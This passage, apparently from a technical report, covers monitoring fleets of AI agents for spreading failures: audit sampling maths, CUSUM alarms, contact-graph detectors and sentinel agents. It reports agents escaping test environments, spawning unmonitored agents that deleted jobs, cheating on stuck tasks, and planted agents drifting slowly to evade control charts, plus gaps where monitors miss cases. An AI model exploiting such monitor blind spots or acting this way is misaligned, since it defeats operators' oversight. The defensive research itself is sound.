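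The retention period should depend on how long a failure can go unnoticed. The alert that exposed the OpenAI outbreak came 68 days after the first note, so an operator that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the records of how it began. A reasonable compromise might be to keep content for a few weeks, keep contacts and hashes for at least several months, and automatically suspend deletion once an alarm goes off. Operators can use hashes to show that two agents read exactly the same text, even after the text is deleted. Hashes cannot match reworded messages, so to trace those the operator has to rely on the contacts or find the failure while the content still exists.

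## How many agents to audit, and how often

A contact graph shows which agents could have passed on a failure, but finding out whether any agent failed requires reading what the agents did. Reading everything is expensive, so an operator may audit a sample instead. At regular intervals, the operator picks agents at random, and a language model or a person judges each one's latest transcript, the record of what it read, wrote and did during a task. The operator acts on the first confirmed case.

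The 10,000 agents in the example fleet complete about 8,300 tasks an hour. The operator needs a large enough sample to detect an outbreak before it reaches 250 agents, the limit calculated earlier for an outbreak that doubles every three hours.

### Why the usual formula misleads

If a share p of the agents is affected and the operator checks n of them at random, the chance of at least one hit is:

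1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of agents are affected, auditing 100 transcripts gives a 63% chance of finding at least one affected agent, and auditing 300 gives a 95% chance. These figures apply to a single sample taken at one moment. During an outbreak the affected share, p, keeps growing, so the operator needs to know how large p will be when an audit first finds an affected agent.

Auditing 100 transcripts every hour takes the same work as auditing 2,400 once a day, but is less likely to let an outbreak grow large. When ten agents are affected, the formula gives a single daily audit a 91% chance of a hit and a single hourly audit only 10%. But an outbreak that the daily audit misses has 24 hours to grow. If five agents are affected when the daily audit takes place, it misses them all 30% of the time, and by the next audit more than 1,100 agents are affected. Averaged over all possible starting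 times, about one outbreak in five would pass 250 agents before the daily audit found it, compared with almost none under hourly audits.

### The prevalence-at-detection rule

Plant inspectors have the same problem, because a new disease spreads while they check a few plants at a time. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, give a simple rule for how far it will have spread when they first find it:

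average prevalence at first detection = rΔ/n

Here r is the growth rate, n is the number of samples in each round and Δ is the time between rounds. The average is the growth rate divided by the sampling rate, n/Δ.

The rule follows from counting expected hits. An operator who checks n/Δ transcripts per hour can expect (n/Δ) × p hits per hour. In an outbreak that has grown exponentially to a prevalence of q, adding up p over all the hours so far gives about q/r. The expected number of hits by then is therefore nq/(rΔ), and the chance that there have been none is:

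e^(−nq/(rΔ))

This is an exponential distribution with a mean of rΔ/n. The operator doesn't need to know when the outbreak began or how many seeds it had. Parnell and colleagues found that the rule held in simulations of spatial spread and in data from real epidemics.

In the example fleet, r is 0.231 per hour. With 100 transcripts an hour, the average prevalence at first detection is 0.23%, or 23 agents, although the operator reads only 1.2% of the tasks. Fleet size matters if the limit is a fixed number of agents, because in a fleet of 100,000 the same sample would find the outbreak at the same prevalence, or 230 agents.

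Real judges miss cases and take time. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, extend the rule to cover both:

average prevalence at first detection = r × e^(rλ) × Δ / (Se × n)

Se is the test's sensitivity. Mastin and colleagues use λ for the time before an infected plant becomes detectable. Delay in reviewing a transcript has the same effect, since the outbreak keeps growing in the meantime.

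| Audit of 100 transcripts an hour | Average number affected at the alarm | Outbreaks that pass 250 agents first |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, instant result | 23 | Almost none |
| Judge catches half the cases | 46 | 0.4% |
| The same judge, with a three-hour review delay | 92 | 7% |
| The same again, with three hours before symptoms appear | 185 | 26% |

The last column matters because the number of agents affected when the alarm goes off varies widely. If the average is 92, half of all outbreaks would trigger the alarm before reaching 64 agents, but 7% would pass the deadline by chance alone.

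An operator can also start from the share of outbreaks to catch in time, x, and work back to the sampling rate:

n/Δ = −ln(1 − x) × r × e^(rλ) / (Se × q)

With a judge that catches half the cases after a three-hour delay, catching 95% of outbreaks before they reach 250 agents requires auditing 111 transcripts an hour, and catching 99% requires 170. The next table gives the 95% figure for other speeds, using the alarm deadlines from earlier.

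| Doubling time | Alarm needed before | Sample with a three-hour review delay | Sample with a 15-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 agents | More than the whole fleet every hour | Over 3,000 an hour |
| 3 hours | 250 agents | 111 an hour | 59 an hour |
| 3 days | 944 agents | 15 a day | 15 a day |

For a slow outbreak, one person could do the reading. For a fast one, cutting the delay helps far more than adding reviewers.

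The same trade-off affects how much to pay for a better test. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding *Phytophthora ramorum*, a plant disease, in British rhododendrons. A field kit could detect an infection after about three days, while inspectors needed 14 days to see it. But the kit detected only 53% of infected plants, against 65% for the better inspectors, and raised the cost per plant from £10 to £16. The same protection cost 1.9 times as much with the kit. Finding the disease 11 days sooner was worth little because it grew by only about 0.3% a day. In the example fleet, where an outbreak doubles every three hours, it would be worth paying up to twice as much per transcript for an equally accurate judge that gave results three hours sooner. If the outbreak took three days to double, it would be worth paying only 3% more.

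### What breaks the rule

The growth rate is usually a guess. If the number of affected agents doubled every 90 minutes instead of every three hours, the average number affected when the alarm sounds would rise from 92 to 370. The deadline would fall to about 60 agents.

Acting on the first case makes sense only for failures that almost never happen without an outbreak, such as an agent copying out a self-replicating instruction. If 2% of the fleet were failing in the same way for unrelated reasons, an hourly sample of 100 would contain about two cases even with no outbreak. Waiting for a second case filters out some one-off failures, but it doubles the average number of agents affected by the time of the alarm, from 92 to 185, and raises the share of late alarms from 7% to 25%.

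Clustered spread hardly reduces the chance of detection if the operator samples agents individually from the whole fleet, but it greatly reduces that chance if the operator samples them in groups. Suppose the fleet consists of 100 teams of 100 agents, and an outbreak has filled two teams. A random sample of 100 agents' transcripts would include an affected agent 87% of the time. An operator who audited one whole team every hour, perhaps because its files are in one place, would have a 2% chance of finding an affected agent in each audit.

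The most serious problem is a judge that misses the same cases every time. The average of 46 agents is for a judge with a 50% chance of recognising each affected transcript. If the judge instead recognised every instance of half the possible kinds of failure and none of the others, its sensitivity would still be 50% in a test that covered all the kinds equally. But it would catch half of all outbreaks at an average of 23 agents and never catch the rest, however large the sample. A person who reads some of the transcripts that the judge passed might notice the gap, and so might a second judge on a different model, although different models often make the same mistakes.

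### Weighted sampling

A uniform sample gives every agent the same chance of selection. If the operator has some idea where failures are likely to start, a weighted sample can find them sooner.

Agents stuck on a task are good candidates for an audit. On the OpenAI agents' message board, 93% of the tasks discussed came from the unsolved 22% of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a test's target is offline or the task is impossible. In ordinary work, an operator could use repeated errors or unusually long running times as signs that an agent is stuck.

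The table applies the OpenAI proportions to the example fleet, with the same judge and a three-hour review delay. It also gives the result if the operator guessed wrong and all the cases are among the other agents.

| Share of the sample spent on stuck tasks | Average affected at the alarm if 93% of cases are there | Average if all cases are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (uniform) | 92 | 92 |
| 50% | 43 | 144 |
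| 80% | 27 | 360 |
| 100% | 22 | Never found |

Drawing half of the sample from stuck tasks gets most of the benefit at a tolerable risk. The 93% figure may overstate the benefit because it is based on the tasks agents discussed, not the agents on the board.

Well-connected agents also warrant extra checks. An agent that reads many other agents' work is likely to meet a carrier early, which makes it useful for detection. An agent whose work many others read may be affected no sooner than average, but could do more damage. One way to account for both is to weight each agent by its chance of being affected times the number of agents it could reach.

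New batches of agents are also worth checking because they may have a new model or new instructions, which makes earlier clean audits weak evidence about them. Suppose the operator launches 200 agents and 10% of them start to fail. A uniform sample would include only two of the new agents each hour and would take five hours on average to find a failing one. Checking 20 of the new agents in the first hour would give an 88% chance of finding one.

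Every agent should have some chance of being audited, whatever the selection weights. Anthropic does not monitor steps in which an agent uses no tools, reasoning that they cannot be dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that agents could use those steps to plan or to persuade someone, and recommends a small random chance of review for every output, however harmless it looks. Random review also makes it harder for an agent to work out what goes unmonitored.

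### Pooled checking

In pooled checking, the operator combines material from many transcripts, asks the judge whether anything in the pool looks wrong, and opens the individual transcripts only if the answer is yes. Medical laboratories mix blood samples in the same way to save tests. If one sample in 1,000 is positive, testing in pools of 32 takes about 6% as many tests as testing each sample separately.

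Pooling saves less when a language model does the checking, because the cost of a check depends mainly on how much text the model reads. Reading 32 full transcripts together costs about as much as reading them one at a time, and they may not fit into the model's context. Pooling is more useful with short extracts. If the operator takes 500 tokens from each task, such as what the agent wrote to shared files or sent to other agents, checking 200 tasks together costs about as much as checking one 100,000-token transcript. Forty-two such checks an hour would cover the whole example fleet.

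Pooling can also expose repetition across agents. One agent's request for an unusual file is weak evidence of a problem, but the same request from five agents on unrelated tasks is a good reason for the judge to flag it.

A judge may overlook a single bad extract among 200, but pooling at this price can still find an outbreak sooner than reading full transcripts. If the judge catches half the cases in full transcripts, pooling is faster as long as the judge catches more than 0.25% of cases in the pooled extracts. It would catch none if the extracts left out the part of the transcript that showed the failure.

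Pooling saves little work when failures are common. If 2% of agents were failing for unrelated reasons, about 98% of pools of 200 would contain at least one such failure, so the operator would have to open nearly all of them. Pooling also increases the risk from hostile text, because an instruction aimed at the judge could distort its verdict on the whole pool instead of on one transcript.

### What laboratories review

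The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as summarised by thezvi and by another blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two automated monitors review the company's internal use of its models afterwards. One reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, while the other also reads its input. Both cover most but not all internal users.

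| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a large effect, from common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
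| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The fuller monitor also reads anything that the output-only monitor flags, and about half of the text from agent software reaches it at some point. Further automated filters choose around 50 cases a week for researchers to read. These filters reduce false positives about 185-fold but, according to thezvi, in two cases they also removed most of the true positives. If these losses are random, a spreading failure will soon produce another case that gets through, but if they follow a pattern, the filters may keep removing every case it produces.

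The low rates would detect a fast outbreak in the example fleet far too late. If the operator sampled 5% of whole tasks, with the same judge and delay as before, the alarm would come after an average of 22 agents were affected. At 0.2%, the average would be about 550, and 64% of outbreaks would pass the 250-agent deadline before the alarm. Anthropic samples individual steps, which helps if a failure is visible throughout a task. In a task with 30 model calls, a 0.2% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of the calls.

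Unmonitored activity can matter more than the sampling rate. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletions. In another case, contractors' traffic ran without the usual biological-risk classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped their flags from being logged. Comparing the number of transcripts agents produce with the number monitors process would be an easy way to notice such gaps.

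Anthropic monitored testing less closely than everyday work. It says it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a model reached outside systems during a test in January 2026 and that the company did not discover this until August. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, another incident, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal agent use and added a classifier to its own cybersecurity tests to block escape attempts as they happen.

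OpenAI's monitoring had likewise concentrated on internal coding, and the company now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Its goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an outbreak in the example fleet would grow by 26% in that hour, but one that doubled every ten minutes could grow 64-fold. The goal also excludes any delay between an agent's action and the monitor's flag.

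### When a cheap monitor should read everything

A cheap monitor that reads every transcript in the fleet can find an outbreak sooner than a careful judge that reads a sample, even if the monitor misses most cases. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the affected transcripts it reads, and the operator can afford to have it read 100 of the fleet's 8,300 transcripts each hour. A monitor that read all 8,300 would find an outbreak sooner on average if it caught just over 1% of the affected ones. The two would cost the same if the monitor cost about 1/83 as much per transcript.

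The difficulty is false alarms, since a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of transcripts would produce 83 an hour. The operator could therefore have the careful judge read what the monitor flags, much as Anthropic does, and also read some of the transcripts that the monitor passed. If it read 20 of those an hour, the careful judge would find an outbreak that the monitor could not recognise after it had reached about 130 agents on average, not counting any review delay. That is late, but in most cases still within the deadline.

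Full coverage makes most sense when failures spread too fast for a sample to catch them in time or when a single case could do serious harm. A sample has a good chance of finding a contagious failure because the number of cases keeps growing, but an isolated failure stays rare. If each of the four incidents that Anthropic found among 481 million transcripts had appeared in only one transcript, a 0.2% sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Even a 25% sample would have missed all four about a third of the time.

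## Anomaly alarms on message traffic and agent behaviour

A lightweight monitor that reads every transcript constantly raises flags, most of them false, so the operator needs a rule for deciding when they indicate an outbreak. Some automatic alarms count flags, others look for similar content from many senders, and trained detectors score each agent on what it writes and whose messages it receives.

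### Alarms on counts

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. Suppose a monitor in the example fleet flags four messages an hour on average when nothing is spreading, and the alarm sounds if it flags ten or more in any hour.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up smaller excesses over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Each hour the operator updates a running total:

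S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the number of flags in hour t, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit, h. With μ = 4, k = 2 and h = 8, an hour with more than six flags raises S by the excess, and an hour with fewer lowers it by the shortfall. S never goes below zero, so a quiet month cannot offset the flags from a later outbreak.

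The table compares a fast outbreak, which adds 1, 2, 4 and then 8 flags an hour, with a slow one that adds a steady 3.

| Hour | Flags, fast outbreak | CUSUM total | Flags, slow outbreak | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 (alarm) | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | – | – | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | – | – | 7 | 8 (alarm) |

In the fast outbreak, both rules raise the alarm in hour 4. In the slow one, the count never reaches ten, but CUSUM raises the alarm in hour 8.

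Real counts vary by chance, so even the slow outbreak can push an hour's count to ten. If flags arrive independently, this would take about six hours on average, slightly less than CUSUM's seven to eight. But in a healthy fleet, a threshold of ten would give a false alarm about every five days, compared with about every ten weeks for CUSUM. Raising the threshold to 12 would cut false alarms to one every six or seven weeks, closer to CUSUM's rate, but detecting the slow outbreak would then take about 19 hours, more than twice as long as with CUSUM.

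A sustained increase like this is plausible. In Microsoft's test, each agent forwarded the request to just one other, so the number of suspicious messages per hour would have stayed roughly level. CUSUM has less of an advantage when an outbreak doubles every three hours. If the monitor flagged one message an hour for every ten affected agents, both rules would raise the alarm at hour 18, when 64 agents were affected.

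Count alarms also respond to changes unrelated to contagion. If the operator doubled the fleet, the normal rate would rise to eight flags an hour and CUSUM would typically raise the alarm within about four hours. Dividing flags by the number of tasks completed would prevent this, but not if the new agents ran on a model that triggers the monitor more often.

What an alarm counts matters at least as much as the rule. Crashes and stalls are easy to count, but an alarm that counts only these will miss most ordinary errors. Of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72 ended with a wrong output and only 23 with no answer. Symptoms typically appeared five steps after an invented fact and eight or nine steps after a misread observation, although the second figure comes from only ten cases.

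### When normal behaviour changes

The value of μ goes out of date as agents take on new work, so an operator might recalculate it from recent data, but this can hide an outbreak. Suppose μ is the average of the previous 24 hours. The slow outbreak raises that average by an eighth of a flag every hour, and the CUSUM total peaks at 4.5 before falling back, so the alarm sounds only if chance variation sets it off. If μ were averaged over a full week, the alarm would sound in hour 9, only one hour later than with a fixed μ.

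Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the same problem for a whole population of agents. They asked every agent the same questions at regular intervals, converted the answers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and reduced the state of the population to one number per time step. A control chart raised an alarm if that number moved too many standard deviations from its average.

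With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated false alarms as agents learned new facts. An adaptive baseline, taken from the last 200 steps, mostly avoided them. The researchers then had one of the five agents switch from real answers to a planted phrase. The chart detected the switch when it took ten steps, but when it took 800, the baseline moved along with the population and the readings stayed mostly within the limits. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and settled at a lower level.

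Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, planted agents that change slowly enough can shift the population without noticeably raising the alarm rate. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline also comes from recent data. In simulations that used a simple rule in place of the language model, 100 planted agents passed the phrase to 57% of the others in the largest population, which had 100,000 agents. The chart raised no more alarms than it did with no planted agents.

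The planted agents, though, took 1,600 steps to reach full strength, eight times the length of the baseline. A failure that doubles every three hours would grow too quickly to escape a week-long baseline in this way. Slow drift is more worrying, such as small shifts in behaviour that might pass from model to model and compound. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker.

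A sensible compromise is to run two versions of the alarm. One would use a recent baseline and could trigger an automatic response. The other would compare the fleet with a period that somebody has checked by hand, and a person would review its alarms, many of which would be caused by legitimate changes. Helm and colleagues also suggest running a control chart and a CUSUM side by side, because one might catch a slow change that the other misses. Their charts used data from the whole run, including later steps, so a live version would need a fixed reference period. An attacker active during that period could distort the reference.

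### Repeated content from many senders

Defences against internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, offer a way to recognise a failure nobody has described in advance. EarlyBird, which Singh and colleagues presented in 2004, looked for strings of data that appeared often and travelled between many senders and receivers. A spreading worm produces this pattern because it has to send its code to every computer it infects. Some other traffic, including spam and standard protocol text, produces it too, so EarlyBird needed exceptions for it.

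An agent, however, can pass on a failure in its own words. Suppose each agent that forwards a message changes one word in 20 at random. A 40-word passage would survive one hop unchanged 13% of the time and three hops only 0.2% of the time. An eight-word phrase would survive three hops 29% of the time, but short phrases also appear in unrelated messages by coincidence. If agents rewrite the message completely, exact matching finds nothing.

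Comparing vectors instead of words can catch paraphrases, because texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also produces more false matches, since agents on the same project write about the same things. A message's meaning can also drift, as happened with the message about AI rights that Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked.

Web addresses, commands, file names and account numbers stop working if an agent paraphrases them, so the operator can extract these items from messages and count how many different agents send each one. In the AI Village, the agents' accounts of the invented mailing list changed, but its name stayed searchable. When no text survives, counting what agents do after reading a message can still detect the spread. In Vaid's networks, for example, cheating could spread as a strategy, with each agent writing its own code.

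Agents can repeat the same behaviour without having picked it up from one another. For example, some of Anthropic's agents independently chose the same name for a code branch, which would probably have set off a repetition alarm. The contact graph can help show whether a behaviour spread between agents. If 20 agents send the same unusual command and 18 of them had earlier read a message containing it, contagion is likely. If only two had, a shared prompt or model is a better explanation.

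Growth can be a warning sign even without matching content. In 2003, Zou and colleagues proposed a worm detector that estimated the growth rate of suspicious network scans and updated the estimate as new data arrived. It raised an alarm when the estimate settled at a positive value. A worm grows exponentially at first, whereas a burst of unrelated traffic usually jumps and then levels off.

For an outbreak that doubles every three hours, that value would be about 26% an hour. The method works no matter how much agents reword their messages, as long as the monitor still flags a steady share of them. It is unreliable at very low counts, where one extra flag can look like rapid growth, and it would miss failures that spread at a steady rate. A series of new launches, like those that swelled OpenAI's message board, could also look like contagion.

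### Detectors that use the contact graph

An agent's behaviour may look normal on its own but suspicious when compared with that of the agents it talks to. Several research groups have therefore trained detectors on graphs in which each agent is a point and each message is a link. Most of their experiments involve small groups of agents that answer quiz questions together while planted attackers push wrong answers. In other experiments, attackers put false information in an agent's memory or try to get agents to misuse tools.

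*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each agent's statements and the messages on each link into vectors. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector with information from its neighbours and from the messages they sent. After several updates, the network estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker, and the system cuts the outgoing links of agents with high probabilities. The network learns from conversations in which the researchers have labelled the attackers.

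Wang and colleagues trained the detector on groups of eight agents and tested it on groups of up to 80 without retraining. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds from 51% to 12%. In a group of 80, the share fell from 23% to 2%. Results varied with the model. In all four network shapes, when agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku faced tool attacks, more of them misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it.

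Operators rarely have labelled examples of the next attack, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only normal conversations for training. Miao, Liu and colleagues added random noise to some agents' vectors to create artificial anomalies, then trained a network to separate these from the normal ones. BlindGuard combines information about each agent, its neighbours and the whole group, and gives an agent a higher score the less it resembles the others on average. This suits the early stage of an outbreak, but once most of a group is affected, the healthy agents could receive the higher scores.

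Miao and colleagues compared the two methods using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacker above a random healthy agent. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows results for false information planted in memory.

| Network shape | G-Safeguard, trained on this attack | G-Safeguard, trained on a different attack | BlindGuard, trained on no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
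| Chain | 95% | 60% | 73% |
| Tree | 94% | 60% | 79% |
| Star | 96% | 64% | 76% |
| Random | 96% | 60% | 78% |

The shape of the network made little difference, but G-Safeguard did little better than guessing on an unfamiliar attack. BlindGuard did better on that attack but worse on the familiar one, so an operator has reason to run both kinds of detector. These figures probably overstate how well either would do in a live fleet, because every test had exactly three attackers and the system always cut off the three highest-scoring agents. The same rule would cut off three agents even in a group with no attackers.

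### Separating attackers from the agents they affect

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard are poorly suited to contagion because they focus on the original attackers, while the agents those attackers persuade also spread the failure. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *INFA-GUARD* by dealing with only the attackers in some trials and with every affected agent in others. When they left the persuaded agents alone, the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks.

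INFA-Guard gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected. It bases them on the agent's latest reply, its average reply and the change since the previous round, because a healthy agent that has just been persuaded should change suddenly. It also uses different network layers for early and late rounds.

INFA-Guard then checks the scores against the contact graph. An infected agent must have caught the failure from a neighbour, so a suspect with no suspicious neighbours is probably a false positive. The system clears such an agent if it is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection score is not rising quickly. Otherwise, it keeps the agent as a suspect and also flags its most suspicious neighbour. If an apparently healthy agent's infection score rises sharply, the system flags both that agent and its most suspicious neighbour. Finally, it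 replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies.

With agents running on GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks left 67.5% of agents misbehaving after three rounds with no defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For memory attacks, the shares were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%. INFA-Guard also beat the alternatives on average when agents were connected in chains, trees or stars. The improvement was smaller in larger groups, and the share of misbehaving agents fell from 20.9% to 9.1% among 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% among 50.

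These figures measure the whole system's performance, including its repairs. When Zhou and colleagues removed parts one at a time, removing the repair step reduced performance the most. The figures therefore don't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate for an operator who wants only an alarm.

All three systems were tested on a much easier task than finding an early outbreak in a large fleet. Three attackers in a group of 50 make up 6% of the group, whereas affected agents make up 0.16% of the example fleet at hour 12 and 2.5% at the deadline. The quiz groups also had a complete record of who spoke to whom. An operator may not have such a record if its agents share files and servers.

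### Tests on other kinds of failure

Detectors do less well on ordinary mistakes than on planted attacks. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents solve escape-room puzzles and checked each action against a known correct answer. They ran 25 detectors on about 17,000 actions, a fifth of them wrong. The best detector trained on fully labelled data reached an AUC of 88%. With labels for only 5% of the failures, the best reached 80%. Detectors trained only on normal actions reached at most 70%, and those with no training labels reached at most 60%.

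The 80% is somewhat encouraging for an operator, since 5% of the failures is fewer than 200 labelled examples. But detectors that worked on one model's mistakes sometimes did much worse on another's. Ma and colleagues also found that the first failure in a chain was slightly harder to catch than the same kind of failure on its own, while those in the middle were generally easier. An alarm may therefore miss the first failure but still catch some of the agents affected by it.

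A complicated detector may also add little over a simple one. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different methods could tell failed runs from successful ones in recorded data. On coding tasks, a simplified version of GUARDIAN, which learns to reconstruct a graph of agent activity and flags whatever it reconstructs badly, had an AUC of 76.7%. A general-purpose detector that used only basic features such as run length and event counts scored 76.5%. An adapted G-Safeguard scored 82.4%, and a simple linear model scored 81.9%. On customer-service tasks, no method reached 70%, even with the complete record.

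Length was a strong clue on the coding tasks because failed runs tended to be shorter, which may not be true elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also judged single runs, so their results do not show how well graph methods detect spread between agents. They do suggest trying a simple detector first and adopting a complicated one only if it clearly does better on the operator's own data.

Disagreement between agents could be another warning sign. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, propose measuring how far apart two models' explanations are before the system accepts an answer. In their experiments, models revised their quiz answers after reading each other's reasoning. On cybersecurity questions, one model corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. On networking questions, the other model changed slightly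 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The experiments measured the accuracy of the answers but did not test an alarm, so it is still unclear how often large disagreements indicate a spreading error.

A monitor can also hold messages for checking before delivery. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes one such check, which needs no retraining of the agents but slows them down. Most operators would probably reserve it for messages that could do serious harm and deliver the rest immediately while the monitor checks a copy.

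### The base-rate problem

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of healthy agents would flag 100 agents in one pass over a healthy fleet of 10,000, or 2,400 a day if it ran hourly. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At that rate, each pass over the same fleet would produce about 6,700 false flags.

The share of flags that are real depends on how common the failure is:

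share real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of agents affected, s is the share of affected agents the detector catches and f is its false-positive rate. AUC gives neither s nor f, but it can be used to estimate s roughly at a chosen f if healthy and affected agents' scores both follow bell curves of the same width. With f set to 1%, a detector with an AUC of 95% would catch about half of the affected agents, one with an AUC of 76% would catch 9%, and one with an AUC of 60% would catch fewer than 3%. G-Safeguard's drop in AUC on the unfamiliar attack would then mean catching one affected agent in 40 instead of one in two.

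The next table uses a detector that catches half of the affected agents.

| Hours since the seed | Agents affected | Real flags per pass | False flags per pass | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 18 | 64 | 32 | 99 | 24% |
| 24 | 250 | 125 | 98 | 56% |

Investigating every flag at hour 12 would mean clearing about 12 healthy agents for each affected one. Tracking the total number of flags is more useful. If false flags are independent, a healthy fleet will usually produce between 70 and 130, so the roughly 131 flags at hour 18 would stand out. This works only if the false-positive rate is stable, because a software update that raised it from 1% to 1.3% would also add about 30 flags.

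Running the detector twice on the same agent has limited value, because the detector is likely to flag a healthy agent doing unusual work both times. If its errors were independent, only one healthy agent in 10,000 would be flagged twice in a row. Waiting an hour for the second pass also gives the outbreak time to grow. If the detector flags the same healthy agents every hour, the operator could count only newly flagged agents.

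### Pooling evidence across linked agents

False positives should be scattered across the contact graph, while cases in an outbreak form chains, so the operator can look for flagged agents that received something from other flagged agents.

Suppose each agent in the fleet recently received content from five others, which gives 50,000 links. If false flags are independent, the detector will flag both ends of a link between healthy agents one time in 10,000, or about five times per pass. There are 250,000 chains of three agents, and the detector would falsely flag all three agents in a chain in one pass out of four. The table compares this with the outbreak at hour 18, assuming that each affected agent passes the failure to one more agent every three hours and that the detector still catches half of the affected agents.

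| Evidence required | False cases per pass | Real cases per pass | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged agent | 99 | 32 | 24% |
| Two linked flagged agents | 5 | 16 | 76% |
| A chain of three flagged agents | 0.25 | 7 | 97% |

Requiring a chain of three misses most individual cases, but the operator needs only one convincing chain to raise the alarm. At hour 12, with 16 agents affected, the fleet would already contain an average of 1.4 such chains. A link should count only if the second agent received the content after the first was affected and before its own behaviour changed.

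The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but linked agents often share a model, a project or a set of instructions. If a false flag on one agent raised the chance of a false flag on a linked agent from 1% to 20%, there would be about 100 false pairs per pass instead of five. The operator could check for this by comparing linked pairs with unlinked pairs that run on the same model and do similar work. If double flags are equally common in both groups, a shared cause is more likely than contagion.

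Missing links have the opposite effect and hide real pairs and chains. If the contact graph records only half of the transmissions, the expected number of real pairs it shows falls from 16 to eight, and of real chains from seven to fewer than two. INFA-Guard's rule for clearing isolated suspects could then clear true cases, because agents that caught a failure through an unrecorded channel, such as OpenAI's package server, would seem to have no suspicious neighbours. It would be safer to keep isolated suspects on a separate list and check whether they share something else, such as a server or a file, that could be the missing channel.

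## Sentinel agents and where to place them

The alarms described so far score the whole fleet at once. An operator can also get early warning from a few sentinel agents, chosen or placed so that what they see, or what happens to them, reveals a spreading failure. The term is used for three kinds of agent. A reader inspects other agents' traffic and reports anything suspicious. A watched worker does ordinary tasks but is checked far more often than its neighbours. A decoy has no real task, so any agent that contacts it is doing something unexpected.

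### Readers

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) describes sentinel agents that read messages and report to a separate coordinator, which decides whether to quarantine an agent. A sentinel can run alongside a single agent, run in a gateway that all messages pass through, or receive a copy of every message. Copying every message to the sentinel gives it the widest view and adds no delay, but its alerts come after the messages have been delivered.

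They tested that arrangement on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks, using a laptop.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four keyword rules | 130 | 50 | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 | 5.6 seconds |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 | 9.5 seconds |

Much of the gap between the two language models came from their alarm thresholds. With a threshold tuned on half of the messages, Qwen3 caught 69% of the attacks in the other half instead of 40%, while its false flags rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. An operator should therefore tune each model's threshold before comparing the models.

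Gemma caught every attempt to extract data but only 68 of 100 false or unsupported statements, which it had to judge from its own knowledge. This suggests that sentinels may struggle to catch ordinary errors. A sentinel cannot know that a supplier charges $400 for a part rather than $40 unless it can look up the price.

Reading every message also takes a lot of computing power. If each of the example fleet's 200,000 daily tasks produced just one message, Gemma would keep 22 such laptops busy around the clock and raise about 23,000 false flags a day. Better hardware would solve the computing problem but wouldn't reduce the false flags. Running simple keyword rules first helps a little. Two precise rules settled 89 of the 1,000 messages without a language model and left the overall result unchanged.

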